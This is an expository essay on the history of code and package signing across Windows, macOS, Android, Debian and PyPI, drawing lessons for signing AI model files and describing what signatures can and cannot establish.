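# Code and package signing history as precedent for signing AI models

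## How signing works and how software and models are distributed

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that recipients can confirm who released it and that nobody has changed it since. It became pressing when publishers began to distribute programs over the internet. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* explains that buyers of packaged software could rely on the brand and the shop, but a download came with neither. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to operating systems. Microsoft announced its Authenticode scheme in June 1996, and Linux distributions such as Debian built signatures into their package installation tools.

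AI developers now release models much as software developers release programs, as files for download, and a few have started to sign them. They can learn from software's long and uneven record with signing. Some platforms refuse to install unsigned code. But in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) announced that PyPI, the main download service for Python packages, would ignore any new signatures publishers uploaded, because the ones it had collected were not proving useful.

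### One file, from publisher to user

A developer finishes version 2.0 of a library and packs it into a single file. The developer is the publisher, the usual word for the person or organisation that releases a package or model. The signing program first computes the file's hash, or digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 64 characters long.

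A hash alone lets a user detect damage. It gives no protection against an attacker who can replace both the file on a website and the hash printed beside it, and as Kalu and Davis note, a checksum carries no evidence of who published the file. For that the publisher needs a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The program then computes

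signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

and anyone who holds the public key can run the matching test:

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = yes or no

Programs sign a file's hash instead of the whole file because public-key arithmetic is slow on long inputs. Microsoft describes the signature as the hash encrypted with the private key, which fits the RSA algorithm, but other algorithms compute the signature differently.

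*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair et al., 2024) lists eight ways signing can fail. The simplest is that the publisher never makes a signature. A publisher can also sign with the wrong key, sign the wrong file, or make a good signature but not put it where users can get it.

A user who has a file, its signature and a public key still cannot tell whose key it is, because the key is only a long number and an impostor could have supplied it. One remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or account. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate after checking the applicant's identity. Under the criteria Microsoft proposed for companies, an applicant had to prove its identity, show a financial rating as evidence that it was still in business, and pledge not to distribute software that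 it knew, or should have known, contained viruses. The user's computer comes with the certificates of a few root authorities already installed, and it follows the chain of signatures from the publisher's certificate up to one of these root certificates.

PGP, a signing system commonly used through the program GPG, has no such authority. People make their own long-lived keys and distribute them, often through public keyservers, and a user who cannot find the right key cannot check the signature. Stufft reported that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures on PyPI in three years. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or carried no usable information about their owner, so a user could meaningfully verify 36% of the keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues tried eight keyservers and found four that worked reliably. They also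 point out that an outside auditor who finds no key cannot tell whether the publisher never made one, never published it, or put it somewhere the auditor did not look.

A publisher who loses the private key cannot sign new versions with it and must persuade users to accept a new key, which is also what an impostor would ask them to do. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures pass verification just as the publisher's do. The response to theft is revocation, an announcement that users must no longer trust a certificate or key, sometimes from a stated date. Certificates and many keys also expire. A user checking an old file then needs to know whether the publisher signed it while the key was valid or somebody else signed it later. For PGP signatures, Schorlemmer and colleagues found no definitive way to tell. To address this, some schemes add a timestamp, a third party's signed statement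 of when a signature existed.

In the last step, a program on the user's side recomputes the hash from the downloaded file, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and compares the signer's name with the name the user expected. Without the name comparison, an impostor's file can pass, because the impostor can hold a valid certificate in another name. The user may also never run the program, and this failure is the hardest to notice because an unchecked file installs and runs just as a checked one does.

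### Who signs, who vouches and who checks

*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, describes four roles in code signing. A developer submits code, a signer guards the keys, a certification authority confirms the signer's identity, and a verifier checks the signed code. The verifier may be part of the product, as in a firmware update, or a shared component such as the operating system.

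The signer can be someone other than the publisher. A registry, the service from which users download packages, can sign whatever publishers upload. According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, this is easier for publishers, but users can no longer detect a malicious change made inside the registry. The maintainers of a Linux repository sign its index (also called repository metadata), which lists the files and their hashes, so one signature covers every package. In identity-based signing, also called keyless signing, the signer uses a short-lived certificate tied to an online account or an automated build workflow. Sigstore, the best-known such system, enters each signature in a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record.

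The table draws on the documentation of Microsoft for Authenticode, the manual of APT (Debian's package installer), Stufft for PyPI and Sigstore's *Overview*.

| Scheme | Who signs | Who vouches for the signer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticode | The publisher | A certificate authority that has checked the publisher's identity | Windows or the browser |
| Linux repository (Debian) | The archive maintainer, who signs the index | The distribution, which ships the archive's key with the system | APT, automatically |
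| PGP on PyPI | The publisher, with a personal key | Nobody in particular; the user has to find the key and judge it | The user, with separate tools |
| Sigstore | The publisher or a build workflow, with a single-use key | A certificate authority that checks an online login, backed by a public log | The user's tool, against an identity the user names |

PyPI left users to decide which keys to trust and to check signatures themselves. Debian handles both for its users. The default installation includes the keys for the default repositories, and by default APT will not download from an archive whose index is unsigned.

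Publishers can sign a file and also sign statements about it, called attestations. Attestations are a common way to convey provenance, the record of which source and build process produced a file. PyPI has dropped PGP and now accepts attestations. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, they combine Sigstore with trusted publishing, in which a build workflow uploads to the registry under its own identity instead of with a stored password or token.

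### How a model reaches a machine

A model artifact is the set of files that make up a released AI model: the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, and any code. The files are stored together in a repository on a registry, which people in machine learning call a hub. The most popular hub, Hugging Face, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). Weights account for nearly all of an artifact's size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 2 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB.

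Few people download these files by hand. A developer names the repository in a line of code, and a loading library downloads the files, caches them locally and loads the model. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the library takes the latest version on the repository's main branch by default. The same line of code can therefore deliver different files next month. A user can request an exact version by its full commit hash, which identifies a saved state of the repository, but this doesn't establish who made that version.

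Some repositories also include Python code that applies the weights, because a configuration file can describe a model assembled from standard layers but not a newly invented one. If the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, the loading library runs that code with the same access as the user's other programs. Siddiq and colleagues explain that weight files in Python's pickle format can run code during loading even without this option.

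Files often pass through other systems between the hub and the user. Companies put caching proxies between their staff and public registries, volunteers and firms run mirrors, and organisations with isolated networks carry files in on removable media. Kalu and Davis stress that a registry's own protections, such as login checks and audit logs, no longer apply once a file leaves the registry. Siddiq and colleagues count tampering in mirrors, proxies and caches among the threats to model users. An attacker who alters a cached copy can keep delivering a malicious version while the original repository remains unchanged.

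Production servers download models automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of machines. In the usual set-up, a helper program downloads the model from a hub or storage service each time a new copy of the server starts. The reference it uses to request the model can later point to something else, and the downloaded files are "verified against nothing". The same clusters can enforce signatures on container images, the bundles that hold the serving software, before starting them. This check can't catch a bad model because the helper downloads the weights afterwards.

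Tools for signing models exist. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one signature over the whole list, in a separate file beside the model. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Checking signatures is still mostly up to the user. IBM, which calls the feature experimental, asks users of its Granite models to install a library, make sure their copy is unchanged, and run a command that names the IBM identity they expect to find on the signature.

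Hugging Face supports a different kind of signature, on individual commits (the recorded changes to a repository). A publisher can mix signed and unsigned commits, which weakens any conclusion about the model as a whole. When Schorlemmer and colleagues measured these signatures, Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's "verified" label.

### What a signature can and cannot establish

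A valid signature from an expected signer shows that the file came from the holder of that key or account (origin) and that nobody has altered the signed content since (integrity). Schemes differ in how much content they cover. Authenticode signs a program's executable code but leaves parts of the file unsigned so that publishers can add further signatures and timestamps. Microsoft therefore claims integrity only for the code, not the whole file.

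A valid signature does not show that the content is safe, and the makers of these systems have said so openly. Microsoft wrote that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". The APT manual says that trusting a Linux archive means trusting its maintainer, and that its packages may still contain malicious code. On PyPI, for example, the package file sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz carries an attestation from the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject. Checking the attestation proves that the file came from that repository unmodified, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the people behind it. If the next release has an attestation from a different identity, or has none, software can detect the change and raise an alarm.

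A signature is limited evidence of origin. According to PyPI, it proves that somebody had access to the identity while the package was built, and a thief with the publisher's key or account has that access too. A signature also can't show whether a model was altered before signing, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises model producers to sign as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, in case an insider alters the model before release. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data can still give the resulting model a valid signature. The coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can add a signed claim about a benchmark score, for example, but the user then knows only who made the claim and still has to judge whether to believe it.

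Microsoft expected signing to make software safer indirectly. It reasoned that publishers who have to put their names to their code would hesitate to distribute anything harmful. This prediction about publishers' behaviour can only be tested against the historical record.

### Five views of how to organise signing

One view, represented here by Authenticode, is that the platform should enforce signing, with the operating system refusing or obstructing unsigned code and certificate authorities or the platform's owner vetting the signers. Another, followed by Linux distributions such as Debian, is that a repository should sign its index once for everyone and the installer should check it. Supporters of PGP want each publisher to hold their own key, so that users need not rely on any intermediary. Sigstore's designers think long-lived keys are the weak point and replace them with online identities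 and a public log. The remaining view is that effort should go into securing the registry itself, through stronger logins, trusted publishing and audit logs, and that publishers' signatures add little once the registry is secure.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that people have measured. These include whether publishers sign and anyone checks signatures when neither is required, whether vetting signers keeps malware out or criminals get certificates too, whether provenance can reveal that an attacker hijacked a release, and whether anyone can withdraw a bad signature after the file has spread. For AI, the disagreement also depends on whether models are similar enough to packages for the answers to apply.

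## The case for platforms that refuse unsigned code

A publisher who signs by choice pays for a certificate, guards a key and adds a step to every release, but gains little if users install unsigned software just as readily. An operating system or a store can change this by blocking unsigned code, or by showing a warning that most people will not click past. All publishers then have to sign to reach an audience. Users need no keys, tools or training, because the system checks signatures against a built-in list of whom to trust. The platform's owner can also block a malicious publisher's software on every machine.

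Android comes closest to this ideal. Its installer has always rejected unsigned apps, so every app people install on an Android phone is signed. Windows and macOS began by letting almost anything run and tightened their rules over many years, with exceptions at nearly every step.

### Windows programs: warnings and reputation

Microsoft needed code signing because of ActiveX, a system that let web pages install programs on a visitor's computer. Internet Explorer could notify users that code was about to arrive, but Microsoft concedes in *Code Signing and Security on the Internet* that they had to judge whether it was safe. Microsoft (1996) launched Authenticode with the certificate authority VeriSign on 7 August 1996. A certificate cost an individual $20 and a company $400. The publisher kept the private key and signed with free tools from Microsoft. The program, signature and certificate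 were in one file, according to O'Reilly's *Microsoft's Authenticode Technology*, so users had nothing extra to find. Internet Explorer checked the signature and warned the user if somebody had changed the code. Twenty software developers had signed by launch day. The following June, Microsoft (1997) announced a second version that added timestamps and revocation checks.

A verified name is little help to a user who has never heard of the company. Microsoft addressed this with SmartScreen application reputation, which it turned on for Internet Explorer 9 testers in 2010. In *Stranger Danger*, Microsoft argued that generic download warnings were accurate in a sense but seldom useful. The new service would warn only about software without a good record.

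When a user runs a downloaded program, Windows sends Microsoft the file's hash and details of any certificate that signed it. text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), by an engineer who works on Microsoft Defender, describes the possible results. Programs with a good record run without a prompt, and a red dialog blocks those that Microsoft knows to be malicious. If the program is unknown or Windows can't reach the service, the user sees a warning and has to confirm. The warning shows the publisher's verified name if the file has a valid signature. If it doesn't, the user has to choose "Run anyway".

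Windows does not require publishers to sign ordinary programs, but it warns users about programs without an established record, which makes unsigned software harder to distribute. Each new version of an unsigned program has a new hash and starts without a record, whereas a certificate carries its record from one version to the next. According to Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*, the warnings can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs to stop. If a publisher signs malware, the certificate loses its good record, and the warnings can return for harmless programs signed with it.

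Microsoft has some evidence that the warnings work. Its *SmartScreen Application Reputation in IE9* describes one attack with hundreds of thousands of downloads. Of the Internet Explorer 9 users who clicked to download the program, 99% deleted it or chose not to run it after the warning. Antivirus software and website blocking caught up only after 11 hours, when the active phase of the attack was over. Microsoft chose the example, though. The warning also appeared because the program had no track record, whether or not it was signed, so the result supports warnings about unfamiliar software more than it supports signing.

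From about 2013 to 2019, Microsoft also accepted a stricter identity check in place of a track record. Software signed with an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which costs more and involves closer vetting, had a good reputation from the first download. Microsoft has since dropped this privilege and tells publishers that avoiding warnings is no longer a reason to pay extra for an EV certificate.

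SmartScreen checks only files that a browser or similar program has marked as coming from the internet, and only the main file the user opens. Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, examines all the code that Windows loads and blocks unsigned files without a good reputation. In February 2026, thirty years after Authenticode, Microsoft announced a plan to go further. *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) says Windows will move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, though users and administrators will still be able to make exceptions for particular apps. It promises a phased rollout but gives no date.

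### Windows drivers: only Microsoft signs

Microsoft has been much stricter with drivers, the programs through which Windows operates hardware. Many run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a malicious driver can take over the whole machine. The 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, introduced the rule that Windows will not load an unsigned kernel driver. Microsoft's *Driver signing* still states this rule. Publishers held their own keys and bought certificates from outside authorities that Microsoft had cross-signed, or vouched for with a certificate of its own.

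Writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) said that under this arrangement the authorities vetted publishers with varying care and gave no assurance that the code was safe. Publishers also had to protect their own private keys, which led to theft and abuse.

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that it would itself sign all new kernel drivers for Windows 10. The operating system didn't enforce this at first, and Microsoft (2016) admitted that the rule had "remained only a policy statement" because the technology and the industry were not ready. Enforcement began with Windows 10 version 1607 in August 2016, but only for fresh installations on computers using Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the software that starts the computer. Windows also kept accepting drivers signed with certificates that outside authorities had issued before 29 July 2015.

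Most of the cross-certificates expired in July 2021. Microsoft is now the only source of new kernel signatures, according to its *Deprecation of software publisher certificates and commercial release certificates*, but drivers with older signatures continued to load. In its April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025, Microsoft withdrew trust from those drivers, except for reputable, widely used ones on an allow list.

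Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes how the change takes effect on a PC. Windows first monitors which drivers the machine loads during 100 hours of use and three restarts. If they all meet the policy, Windows starts blocking drivers that don't. If one fails, the count resets to zero, so Windows may never enforce the policy on a PC that regularly needs an old driver. Once enforcement begins, Windows notifies the user when it blocks a driver, and a printer or network adapter may stop working. Users cannot exempt individual drivers. To remove the policy, they have to turn off Secure Boot, delete the policy files by hand and restart. Businesses that control their machines' Secure Boot keys can write a policy that allows their own drivers.

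A publisher that wants a driver signed today registers with Microsoft using an EV certificate, runs a set of compatibility tests, and uploads the driver with the results. Microsoft checks the publisher's identity, scans the driver for malware, and signs it with a key that never leaves Microsoft. The publisher must resubmit a production driver every time it rebuilds it. If Microsoft suspends the account, the publisher can't release a new driver.

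### macOS: the developer signs and Apple scans

Apple issues a Developer ID certificate to a registered developer, who keeps the private key and signs the app. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded software, has looked for this signature since 2012. But most Mac malware in the couple of years before 2019 had a valid developer signature, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Macs move closer to compulsory notarization* (2019). Apple responded by adding notarization, a scan before release.

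The developer uploads the signed app to Apple, where an automated service scans it for malicious content and checks for signing errors. The app must also use the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions on what a program can do while running. If the app passes, Apple signs and issues a ticket, a small file that records which programs Apple has notarized. Mothers Ruin's *Notarization Tickets* explains that the developer can attach ("staple") the ticket to the app or leave Gatekeeper to fetch it online.

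Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains that when a user first opens an app, Gatekeeper confirms that an identified developer signed it, that nobody has altered it, and that Apple has notarized it. Gatekeeper then asks the user to approve the launch, in case they mistook a program for a document.

The ticket is separate from the developer's signature. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, it shows that Apple received a copy of the app and found no known malware, and anyone in the distribution chain can request one. Apple can cut off a developer by revoking their certificate. Twocanoes' *Apple ramps up fight against malware with notarization stapling and hardening* points out that Apple can also act more narrowly after a key leaks, by revoking the tickets of unauthorised versions.

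Apple phased in the notarization requirement over about a year. In spring 2019, macOS 10.14.5 required notarization for software from developers who were new to Developer ID. That October, the next release, Catalina, extended the requirement to all Mac software distributed outside the App Store. Shortly before Catalina's release, Apple's *Notarizing Your Mac Software for macOS Catalina* (2019) loosened the conditions so that developers could notarize apps without the hardened runtime or with components they had not signed. Apple's *Update to Notarization Prerequisites* (2019) set 3 February 2020 as the date for the full rules to take effect. The Eclectic Light Company's blog post *Hardening and notarization finally arrive in Catalina* (2020) attributes the delay to the many important products that were going to miss the original deadline.

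Users could still open software that failed the check. The newsletter MDJ's *Finally, Notarization* (2020) called notarization the carrot and "the extra hoops to open non-notarized programs" the stick. Until 2024, a user could open such an app by Control-clicking it and choosing to open it anyway. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported that macOS Sequoia removed this shortcut, so users had to go to the privacy and security page of System Settings instead.

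### Android: the same key, and now a name

Unlike Windows, Android required a signature from the beginning but didn't verify the signer's identity. A developer generates a key pair and a self-signed certificate, without involving a certificate authority, and signs the app's package file, called an APK. The phone checks the signature at installation and stores the certificate. It accepts an update only if the same key signed it. An impostor can therefore publish a lookalike app but can't replace the real one on a user's phone or read its stored data. But a developer who lost the key had to publish a new app and ask users to switch.

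Google has revised Android's signature format several times. The original scheme hashed the files inside the APK one by one and left parts of the package uncovered. Version 2, introduced with Android 7.0 in 2016, covers the whole package except the block that holds the signature. Version 3, introduced with Android 9 in 2018, lets a developer change keys by using the old key to sign a statement that names the new one. Phones follow this chain from the old key to the new one. Version 4, introduced with Android 11 in 2020, stores a tree of hashes in a separate file, so a phone can verify a large app piece by piece and start it before the download has finished.

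Under Play App Signing, Google holds the key that creates the signature phones check. The developer signs each upload with a separate upload key, and Google verifies that signature before signing the version that users receive. Google has required this for new apps on its Play store since August 2021. A developer who loses the upload key can ask Google to reset it, so losing a key no longer means losing the ability to update the app. But developers have to trust Google not to sign an altered version, the same weakness that Schorlemmer and colleagues see in registries that sign for publishers.

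None of this shows a user who made an app. Google is now adding that information through developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity and register their apps. Google's *Android developer verification timeline* says that one purpose is to remove "the cover of anonymity from bad actors". Under Google's original plan (2025), any app on a certified device, meaning one that ships with Google's services, would need a verified developer from September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate by F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

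The rule that took effect on 30 September 2026 was narrower than planned. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that it covers apps from participating stores in the four countries. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027. It begins with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and spreads over several months to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

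Users can still install an unregistered app, but not in the normal way. Google's *Android developer verification* lists two routes: adb, a developer's tool that runs on a connected computer, and an "advanced flow" on the phone itself. The advanced flow includes a 24-hour wait, according to Simons (2026) in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*.

By November 2026, Google said, registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Google also says that Play registers 99% of apps automatically, so most developers had little to do. The install figure therefore shows how much of a platform an owner can bring under a new rule if it already runs the main store. It is weaker evidence that publishers comply when a platform leaves them no choice. Developers outside the store would be a better test of that, and the rule has yet to reach most of them.

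### The costs, and how the vendors answer

In all of these systems, approval by the platform's owner now matters at least as much as the publisher's own signature.

| | Who holds the signing key | What the platform's owner adds | What happens without it | How a publisher loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | The publisher | A reputation for the file and certificate | A warning, which the user can usually dismiss | The certificate loses its reputation, or its issuer revokes it |
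| Windows kernel drivers | Microsoft | Tests, a malware scan and the signature itself | The driver does not load | Microsoft suspends the account |
| Mac apps from outside the App Store | The developer | A malware scan and a ticket | macOS blocks the app until the user overrides it in System Settings | Apple revokes the certificate or ticket |
| Android apps | The developer, or Google under Play App Signing | A register of verified developers, enforced in four countries so far | No normal installation from participating stores | Google removes the app from Play and can disable installed copies |

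Fees are the oldest complaint. By 2006 VeriSign was charging $499 for a one-year Authenticode certificate, a lot for someone who gives software away. Prices have since fallen. Microsoft now offers signing for about $10 a month, and its store signs apps for their publishers. Apple's developer membership costs $99 a year. The fee is a bigger obstacle for software that nobody maintains. *OS Deprecation*, from the German media art centre ZKM, warns that nobody can notarize a program whose developer has let the membership lapse, so modern Macs block it by default. Users can override the block if they know where to look.

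SmartScreen can flag small publishers' software even when they pay for a certificate and sign their code. In April 2026 a German maker of research software wrote on Microsoft's support forum that its installers had triggered warnings for more than four months, although antivirus scans found nothing wrong. The company had renewed its certificate with the same authority, but the old certificate's good reputation did not carry over, and a specialist product gets few downloads with which to rebuild it. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent. Its documentation says that publishers have no need, and no way, to submit files for a consumer reputation review, but the Defender engineer's blog recommends submitting a file signed with the new certificate through Microsoft's security portal. The German company had submitted its installer there and was still waiting for an answer.

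Identity checks can also lock out publishers who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Microsoft announced in *Action Required* (NatachaC, 2025) that driver publishers who had not completed verification since April 2024 would have to do so from 16 October 2025. A named contact had to show government identification within 30 days of the request, or Microsoft would suspend the account. One developer replied under the announcement that he had found his account locked in January 2026 when he needed to sign drivers. He said he could not recall any notice, had no button to start the verification, and needed five days to regain access.

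The same check caught two widely used open-source security tools, VeraCrypt for disk encryption and WireGuard for private network connections. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reported Microsoft's reply that it had sent emails and displayed banners, and that it was in touch with both projects to restore their access. After further complaints, Microsoft set up a fast-track process for suspended partners, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft responds to developer backlash after account termination*. Microsoft responded quickly once the cases became public. But because only Microsoft can sign a kernel driver, a suspended publisher can't ship even an urgent security fix until the company restores its account.

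The sharpest dispute is over Android. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must register with Google, accept its contract, pay a fee and provide government identification, even if they never use Google's store. It says F-Droid regards the rule as an "existential threat". Google offers students and hobbyists a limited account that requires neither a fee nor identification. It first capped these accounts at 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50. It has also published a guide for developers who distribute through open-source registries. The campaign's claim that there will be "no opt-out" is too strong, because users can still install unregistered developers' apps through the advanced flow or adb. Still, the new rules leave developers no ordinary way to reach thousands of people while remaining anonymous.

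Vendors generally answer the charge that they hold a veto by saying that users can overrule them. Microsoft promises exceptions for individual apps, Apple says users can turn Gatekeeper off completely, and Google points to its advanced flow. These exits weaken security, because a scammer can talk a victim through them. Vendors also tend to restrict them over time. When Apple removed the Control-click shortcut, Pixel Envy's *MacOS Sequoia Raises the Gatekeeper Walls* predicted that most users would not notice but that developers and other technical people would increasingly have to fight their own tools. Google has tried to design for both groups. It says the checkpoints in its advanced flow are meant to resist scams that rely on coercion, while experienced users can still accept the risk and install what they like.

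## The case for signing the repository's index

Linux distributions also check software automatically, but a user's machine has to trust only one signer, the distribution itself. Debian's archive holds tens of thousands of packages, and no user could judge the keys of everyone who wrote them. The distribution signs one index with its own key, and the installer checks every file against that index, so authors have no extra work to do and users have no decisions to make.

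Signing the index requires very little extra trust. Debian users already give full control of their machines to whatever the archive maintainers publish, so relying on the maintainers' key doesn't require trusting anyone new. Users also don't have to trust the mirrors. Universities, companies and volunteers can host copies of the archive because a mirror operator without the signing key can't alter a package unnoticed.

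### A Debian install, step by step

A package enters Debian when a maintainer uploads it with a signature. The archive accepts it only if the signing key is in Debian's keyring of package maintainers, who sign one another's keys after confirming who holds them. According to the manual of APT, the archive then strips off the maintainer's signature. From that point the archive's own key protects the package, through a chain of files:

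1. The Packages file lists the size and hash of each .deb, the file that contains a package.
2. The Release file lists the hashes of the Packages files.
3. The archive's key signs the Release file.

The user's machine follows the chain in the other direction. When APT updates its lists, it downloads the Release file and checks the signature with the preinstalled key. It then downloads the Packages file and compares its hash with the one in the Release file. When the user installs a package, APT downloads the .deb and compares its hash with the one in the Packages file.

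*All about secure apt*, a guide to this system, gives the Packages file entry for a game called uqm, whose .deb has an MD5 hash beginning 864ec615. (MD5 is no longer secure, and Debian has since moved to SHA-256.) If the operator of a mirror adds a backdoor to the .deb, its hash changes and APT aborts the installation. The operator can put the new hash in the Packages file, but then that file no longer matches the Release file. The operator can edit the Release file too, but can't sign it again without Debian's key, so the signature check fails.

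APT used to only warn about unsigned archives, according to an older version of its manual, but it now refuses them by default. It also raises an error if a previously signed repository no longer has a signature, so an attacker can't avoid the check just by deleting the signature. Users can still override these checks. They also have to obtain the key themselves when they add a repository from outside the distribution, and the manual warns that the chain of trust is broken if they can't get that key securely.

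### Packages signed one by one

Red Hat, Fedora and openSUSE use a different package format, RPM, which can hold a signature inside each package. The installer checks that signature with the distribution's key. Someone who receives an RPM file on a USB stick can therefore verify it with only the file and the key, while a .deb outside its repository usually has no signature to check.

Signing only the packages leaves the repository's index, which lists the packages and their dependencies, open to tampering. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers in *A Look In the Mirror* and found that YUM, then the installer on Red Hat and Fedora, relied on package signatures alone. A malicious mirror could alter the index so that a harmless package appeared to require an old one with a known security hole. YUM would install both, since both had valid signatures.

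Cappos and colleagues ranked signatures on the top-level index (Debian's Release file) above signatures on packages. RPM systems could have both, and openSUSE's installer already checked a signed index in 2008. Cappos's team recommended combining the two methods, which added 2% to 5% overhead in their own package manager, Stork. But Stork's users did not add the optional signatures to the packages they uploaded. APT also supported package signatures, but hardly anyone used them.

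### Signatures that people have to check

A Linux distribution's installer checks the signature on the repository's index every time. Distributions also handle signatures that a person has to check, or has to set up a tool to check, and these often go unchecked.

On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular distribution, and pointed the download link for one edition at an installation image with a backdoor. Linux Mint said that the package repositories were not affected. According to *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, the package manager verified signatures on everything it installed or updated. But new users have to download the image before they have a package manager to check it. The project published a signed list of image hashes on its mirrors, but the download page didn't mention the list or explain how to use it.

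The signed list would have exposed the fake Linux Mint download. *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, records that the attackers compromised the publishing system but not the developers' keys. The attacker claimed to control a "few hundred" installations, out of more than a thousand downloads that day, according to *Hacker Explains How He Put “Backdoor” in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads*.

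Mint's project leader said the alarm came quickly because users found contradictory MD5 hashes, which the project had published in several places. One user in New Zealand found the wrong hash on two downloads and installed neither. Another user had spent hours installing the image and admitted not checking it. The few who checked helped shorten the attack but couldn't protect people who had already installed the image.

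Download counts give a rough idea of how few people check signatures. In 2014 the operator of a mirror for Tails, a privacy-focused distribution, counted 12 requests for the signature of one image and 1,774 for the image itself, or 0.68%. Lunar (2014), in *how many verify their tbb ?*, replied that this was too low because the official instructions link to the signature on Tails' own site. In the same discussion, Schleizer (2014) reported that about 1 in 29 people who downloaded the gateway image for Whonix, a similar system, also downloaded the signature, and that a redesigned page raised this to about 1 in 10. Tor Project's *Tor Browser in numbers* gives 5,000 to 15,000 signature downloads a day, compared with 100,000 browser downloads. All these users had sought out privacy software and had more reason than most to be careful, yet some who downloaded a signature may never have checked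 it.

The rate is lower still among the general public. Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US internet users for *Towards Usable Checksums* (2018) and found that 1.7% checked the integrity of programs they downloaded. They then asked 40 people to compare hashes by eye, and more than a third missed a mismatch. The participants looked mostly at the first few characters, which the researchers had made identical. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification* (2020), Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues found that 88.6% of participants did not notice published hashes, did not understand them, or did not know how to use them.

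Experts also skip signature checks. Debian's maintainers package software from other projects, known as upstream. Their tool uscan downloads new upstream versions and verifies the signatures automatically if the maintainer has stored the upstream project's public key in the package. By 2017 another tool was reminding maintainers to use this feature, according to *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* (2017). Yet when a colleague asked whether Debian verified upstream signatures, Tomaselli answered, "It seems we do not!" (*python devs are planning to stop signing with gpg*, 2024). The question had come up because of CPython, the standard version of the Python language, which had published PGP signatures since at least 2001.

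Brockmeier (2024), in *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*, reported Debian developer Stefano Rivera's explanation that the package's maintainers had never got around to setting up the signature check, or hadn't thought it important. Fedora, by contrast, verified CPython's signature in every build. Debian's users therefore had an automatic check on everything after the upload, but relied on a maintainer's diligence for the step before it.

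Rivera promised to fix this, but CPython was about to replace PGP with Sigstore, which uscan did not support. In the discussion of *PEP 761*, which proposed the change, a Debian developer wrote that maintainers would have to verify new releases by hand, which had been "the status quo until a week ago". The Python project adopted the proposal in November 2024 and stopped providing PGP signatures starting with Python 3.14.

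AI coding assistants, which now install packages for many developers, don't make up for this. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which an assistant had to install research software. In 9 trials, the assistant opened a signature or similar evidence before installing, and it never ran a verification command. Shan concluded that verification has to be built into the program that runs the assistant. Much the same reasoning put signature checks into APT.

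### Old lists with valid signatures

Automatic checking can accept an outdated index because its signature remains mathematically valid. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* explains that the user's machine can verify that the distribution signed the index, but not that the index is current.

Cappos and colleagues described two ways to exploit this. In a replay attack, a mirror serves an old signed index that lists a package version with a known security hole. A user who installs that package for the first time gets the vulnerable version. Machines that already have a newer version are mostly safe, because most package managers won't downgrade. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the index that the machine has already downloaded, so the machine finds no updates. The attacker then waits for somebody to discover a hole in software the machine already runs. In 2008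 neither APT nor YUM could detect either attack.

An attacker would first need a mirror, which the researchers showed was easy to get. They invented a company and an administrator, leased a server for $200 a month, and applied to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu. All five accepted the mirror, which soon received requests from clients including military and government computers.

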